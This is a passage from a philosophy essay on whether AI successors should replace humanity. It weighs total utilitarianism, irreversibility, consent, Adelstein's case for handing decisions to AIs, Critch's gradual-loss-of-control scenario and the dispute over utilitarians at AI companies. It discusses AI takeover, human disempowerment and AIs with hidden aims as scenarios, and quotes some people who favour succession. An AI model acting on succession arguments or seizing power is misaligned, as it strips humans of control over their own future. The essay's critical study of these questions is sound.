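This caution can disappear if we include welfare elsewhere. Suppose distant planets contain a million units whatever we do. The square-root score is then 1,000.0005 if we keep humanity and 1,000.005 if we replace it, so replacement is better again. Our willingness to gamble with humanity's future would depend on how well life goes in places we can't affect, much as the average view makes it depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

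Neither response gives a fully satisfying rule. But a person can reasonably be more confident that a 99 per cent chance of an empty world is a bad bet than that expected total welfare should decide everything. People who accept the arithmetic still need evidence for the probability and a way to learn more before they act.

### When the step can't be undone

People can learn from an ordinary bad bet, but nobody would be left to learn from a failed replacement. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* adds that we don't fully understand consciousness, meaning or value, so we might destroy things whose importance we haven't yet recognised. Being able to stop the transition would give people some protection. They could also decide in advance what they would need to know before it began.

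The utilitarian philosopher Matthew Adelstein has proposed such conditions for a related step. Writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), he argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that humans should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions. He would first want strong evidence that the AIs had no hidden aims, were good at philosophy, and would change their values only for good reasons. They would also need to be far more intelligent than us and have a record of good decisions in lower-stakes work, such as running a company.

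None of these conditions requires the AIs to be sentient, because Adelstein argues for transferring power, not for replacing humanity. A wise AI with no feelings could govern well, but a world containing only such AIs would have no value on the total view. Someone who wanted to replace humanity would have to meet Adelstein's conditions, or similar ones, and also show that the successors would have good lives. In a comment published by Forethought, a reader doubts that people could even verify, once and for all, that an AI's aims were what they seemed.

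Adelstein also worries about the opposite mistake. He thinks that short-term actions to prevent a handoff make it less likely ever to happen, and that AIs might lock in the moral beliefs of the twenty-first century. These are reasons to keep the question open but not to hurry, because people who wait can still change their minds.

### Permission and consent

Even if the measurements were good and replacement would be better, whether we have a reason to bring it about is a separate question. O'Brien distinguishes the claim that a vast population of simple animals would be better than a happy humanity from the claim that we have a reason to create it, and he calls the difficulty of accepting the second claim the Normative Problem. Some people trust their judgment about what to do in possible cases more than their judgment about the value of imaginary worlds, so for them this problem may count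 more heavily against the total view.

Someone can accept the ranking but appeal to moral constraints to deny that it gives us a reason to act. O'Brien describes the reply that if every route to a better population is impossible or impermissible, we can't have a moral reason to take one. Killing people to make room for successors, or sterilising them by force, would violate constraints that most people accept. Reproductive freedom also protects people who want human children, even if every human child makes the total smaller than it could have been.

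But people can lose the ability to raise children without anyone forbidding it. In a 2024 post, *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how this might happen. Once AI can do all human work, industries that machines also need, such as mining, construction and freight, could grow without people, while those that serve only humans, such as healthcare, farming and education, could decline. Critch expects between 1 and 10 per cent of humans to willingly accept this and to gain power as it continues, until they die too.

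Critch estimates about a 50 per cent chance that humanity goes extinct through a gradual loss of control, in addition to a 35 per cent chance that it loses control of one of the first highly capable systems and dies out. These are personal forecasts, and many people would give much lower figures. Gradual loss of control matters here even if it is unlikely, because every transaction might be voluntary even though most people never agreed to the result.

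It is unclear what would count as humanity's agreement to be replaced. Requiring unanimity would let any one person prevent replacement forever, while a majority rule would let 51 per cent of people end something that belongs equally to the other 49 per cent. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* goes further and denies that people alive today have any right to make such a decision for all possible future humans. This seems too strong, since every decision not to have a child also affects whether someone will exist. But a vote for extinction differs from a couple's decision about their own children because it would also decide whether everyone else could have any.

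Adelstein suggests that a good handoff could come from giving AIs political and economic rights, after which they would eventually make nearly all decisions because there would be so many of them. He sees this as an extension of liberal democracy, in which people already hand power to representatives. But voters can remove their representatives, and a small human minority couldn't outvote trillions of AIs. The reader who commented on his argument suggests that humans might not notice much difference between this and rule by a single benevolent AI.

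Adelstein replies that keeping power in human hands could disenfranchise far more beings, because digital minds may vastly outnumber us. This is a serious objection if those minds will exist anyway, but it gives less reason to create them, since beings who never exist are not disenfranchised. He also suggests that humans could keep control of nearby resources, and so keep a say in the decisions they cared about most.

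### Utilitarian reasons to follow ordinary rules

The utilitarian case for a firm disposition against killing also applies to other ordinary rules, such as those against deceit and seizing power. People who calculate the consequences each time make mistakes, and their mistakes tend to favour what they already wanted to do.

Even careful planners could approve mostly bad plans if good ones are very rare. Suppose only one in a thousand plans to replace humanity would improve the world, and planners judge each plan correctly 95 per cent of the time. Out of a thousand plans, they would probably approve the good one and about 50 bad ones, so an approved plan would have less than a 2 per cent chance of being good. The danger also grows with the number of decision-makers who can act alone. If ten companies each have an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead, there is a 40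 per cent chance that at least one will.

On the total view, though, frequent mistakes aren't enough to justify the rule. A nearly 2 per cent chance of a thousandfold gain is still worth about 19 times as much as the human future. The utilitarian needs to add that breaking the rule gains very little. If the successors would flourish, people could find this out openly, persuade others and go ahead later, and a delay of a few generations loses little value if the future is long. Following the rule would then avoid nearly all the bad plans and lose hardly any of the good ones.

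This argument weakens if the utilitarian is certain that other people will never agree, because waiting for consent would then mean giving up the larger total forever. A utilitarian could still respect the refusal because others will be less willing to cooperate with someone who overrides it, or because utilitarianism might be wrong.

### Uncertainty between moral theories

A natural way to handle doubt about moral theories is to treat it like doubt about facts. Suppose a person gives 10 per cent credence to the total view, on which replacement gains 1,000 units, and 90 per cent to a theory on which it loses 50 units. The expected gain is 100 units and the expected loss is 45, so on this approach she should support replacement even though she thinks it is probably wrong.

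The theory with the largest numbers tends to determine the result, as with the 1 per cent chance of sentience. The calculation also assumes that a unit on one theory is worth the same as a unit on the other, though nothing in either theory determines this exchange rate. If we decided that the second theory's loss should be 150 on a common scale, the expected loss would be 135 and the answer would reverse.

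A moral parliament gives each theory a share of influence instead of adding up its units. In Adelstein's example, if 50 per cent of people would accept the total view after ideal reflection, 30 per cent a person-affecting view and 20 per cent a critical-level view, AIs would decide as a parliament with those proportions would. He intends this for a world with no objective moral truth. If there is such a truth, he would like AIs to find and follow it.

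Members of such a parliament would have good reason to bargain. Adelstein estimates that the ideal world on a critical-level view might have only about 1 per cent of the value possible on the total view, if the most efficient way to produce welfare is through lives barely worth living. The ideal world on the total view might be worse than nothing on the critical-level view. But very happy digital minds are good on both views, and the person-affecting members would care mostly about people who already exist. Our region of space could therefore be governed by current human values while distant regions produced as much value as possible, which resembles Shulman and Bostrom's unequal division of resources.

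The case for letting AIs follow the true theory is more troubling. Adelstein expects that if humans remained in control and learned that they ought to create the repugnant conclusion's world, they probably wouldn't do it, and he treats this as a reason to expect better results from AIs. But if people still refused after thinking carefully, their refusal could be evidence that the theory was wrong. Philosophers often test theories against such judgments, and a system that acted on its conclusions regardless of them would remove that test when it mattered most.

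### The dispute over utilitarians at AI companies

An essay in AI Frontiers argues that this is already a practical danger, because a large fraction of people developing AI hold or lean towards total utilitarianism and might accept a risk of human extinction for the sake of enormous AI welfare. It calls their influence an "insider threat" and suggests that the US government could block it once AI research needs fewer human researchers.

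Much of the essay's evidence concerns social and professional ties between leaders of AI companies and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It mentions marriages, a shared house and a preference for hiring fellow utilitarians. Such ties may explain how ideas spread, but they are weak evidence that any particular person would risk extinction.

The essay also describes a distinction sometimes used at Bostrom's former institute in Oxford. "X-risk" meant a threat to all intelligent life that originated on Earth, including AIs, while "hx-risk" meant a threat to humans. If humans died out and happy AIs took over, the hx-risk would have come true but not the x-risk. People can use these terms without thinking that human extinction matters less, but the distinction affects how a total utilitarian should judge risks.

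For example, suppose delaying AI would reduce the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, but 100 million people would die whom faster medical progress could have saved. One per cent of eight billion is 80 million, so the delay would be expected to save fewer lives than it loses. It is therefore not worthwhile if successors would replace all the welfare that humanity would have produced later, but it clearly is if extinction would end all future welfare. A utilitarian who expects such successors could accept more risk to humanity and still regard its extinction as a terrible loss.

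AI Frontiers relies on Critch for the number of people who would welcome replacement. It reports his estimates that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and about 5 per cent because they think AI will be fitter to survive. In his 2024 post, Critch gives a looser figure that doesn't separate these reasons. He thinks more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10 per cent, are okay with causing human extinction to serve other goals.

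Critch bases his figures on his impressions from conversations with hundreds of colleagues, not on a survey. The colleagues weren't a random sample, and people with unusual views about extinction may be especially likely to discuss them with someone who works on the subject. In a press report reproduced in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, the Microsoft researcher Jaron Lanier says few people hold such beliefs, but those who do are in positions of great influence.

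The people accused write more cautiously than the charge suggests, though not entirely reassuringly. Adelstein says that the best future involves humans "being disempowered in some sense", but he argues for better decisions, not for getting rid of the people who used to make them. AI Frontiers also quotes Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, as writing that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. The essay acknowledges that he was comparing AI control with rule by one person, not with democracy. Bostrom and Shulman put forward their propositions about digital minds "very tentatively", without officially endorsing them.

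Other philosophers have asked whether extinction might be good without recommending it. Cook (2025) quotes the utilitarian Roger Crisp, who claims only that extinction might be good and that the question deserves much more attention. Qureshi and Wiblin report that Mogensen examines arguments for extinction based on animal suffering and on negative utilitarianism, but still thinks we should believe that extinction would be very bad.

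Utilitarians also dispute the essay's reasoning. In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, one participant complains that the essay rejects impartiality merely because it leads to an unwelcome conclusion, and that slave owners would have disliked impartial conclusions too. The comparison is a useful warning about self-interest, but slave owners wronged living people, whereas possible successors have no complaint if nobody creates them.

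Another participant criticises eigenism, the alternative the essay recommends. On the theory's own figures, a family dog has about 75 per cent of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined. Eigenism also does not reliably avoid replacement, since it can favour successors who are much happier than us and carry enough of our culture. The essay's warning about total utilitarianism could be right even if eigenism is a poor alternative.

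### Support for succession on other grounds

Some prominent supporters of AI succession aren't trying to maximise welfare. Guillaume Verdon, who writes as Beff Jezos, helped popularise accelerationism, the view that people should speed up technological progress. In a passage quoted in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he argues that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it into entropy, and that people should help this process along.

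Unfeeling factories spread across a galaxy might do this better than any civilisation of happy beings, but on the total view they would have no value. Verdon's argument also needs a reason to think that what physics makes likely is good, since epidemics also spread easily and are bad. Bostrom and Shulman reject this kind of reasoning when they warn that unregulated evolution may lead to bad outcomes by favouring whatever reproduces fastest in the short run.

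Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is harder to classify. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes his remarks that AI could "displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". AI Frontiers counts him as an accelerationist, but also quotes him as saying that extinction would be OK if humans were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be. That is a claim about value, but it doesn't specify whether the best universe is the happiest, the most intelligent or something else.

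The same is true of others who see AI as humanity's heir. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports that Google's co-founder Larry Page called digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and that the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella wants to build a "worthy successor" to humankind. Critch's list of motives includes anger at humanity, love for an artificial partner, the feeling that AIs are our children, and caring more about one's own short-term goals than about human survival.

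These differences affect which evidence would change a person's mind. If scientists proved that the successors couldn't feel anything, a total utilitarian would have to oppose replacement, but someone who wanted to maximise intelligence or energy use could still support it.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that the belief that AI should replace humanity spreads because it comforts people who build AI and know that it is dangerous. Developers who think replacement is good can see themselves as heroes instead of threats. One commenter objects that the essay analyses its opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI. A comforting belief may still be true, but people who find it comforting have a reason to check it more carefully.

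### What people think about extinction

AI Frontiers calls it profoundly undemocratic to guide AI by a view that the vast majority of the public rejects. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested some of the relevant judgments by asking roughly 2,500 people in Britain and the United States to compare a future without a catastrophe, one in which a catastrophe kills most people, and one in which it kills everyone. Participants thought that humanity should prevent extinction, but most didn't find the step from most people dying to everyone dying worse than the step from no catastrophe to most people dying.

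The researchers concluded that people were focusing on the immediate deaths. More participants found extinction uniquely bad when it involved less direct harm, when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences, or when it would prevent an extremely good future. This counts against the idea that a peaceful transition would remove most people's objections, because without the deaths to think about, people may notice the loss of humanity more. But participants also cared about how good the lost future would have been, so the prospect of happy successors might change some of their answers.

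*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus, Mogensen and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments, with nearly 5,800 participants, on how people judge populations of different sizes. Participants preferred populations with higher total welfare and also those with higher average welfare. They even favoured adding suffering people to a world whose inhabitants were more miserable on average, because this raised the average. When the researchers encouraged them to reflect, their preference for a higher total became stronger.

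Participants also wanted more happy people than unhappy ones before calling a population good overall, and they thought creating happy people was good, not merely neutral. These answers don't fit any of the simple formulas, and they give some support to both the total view and its rivals. But the participants were judging human populations, and someone who thinks it is good to create another happy human may still refuse to have a happy machine take that human's place.
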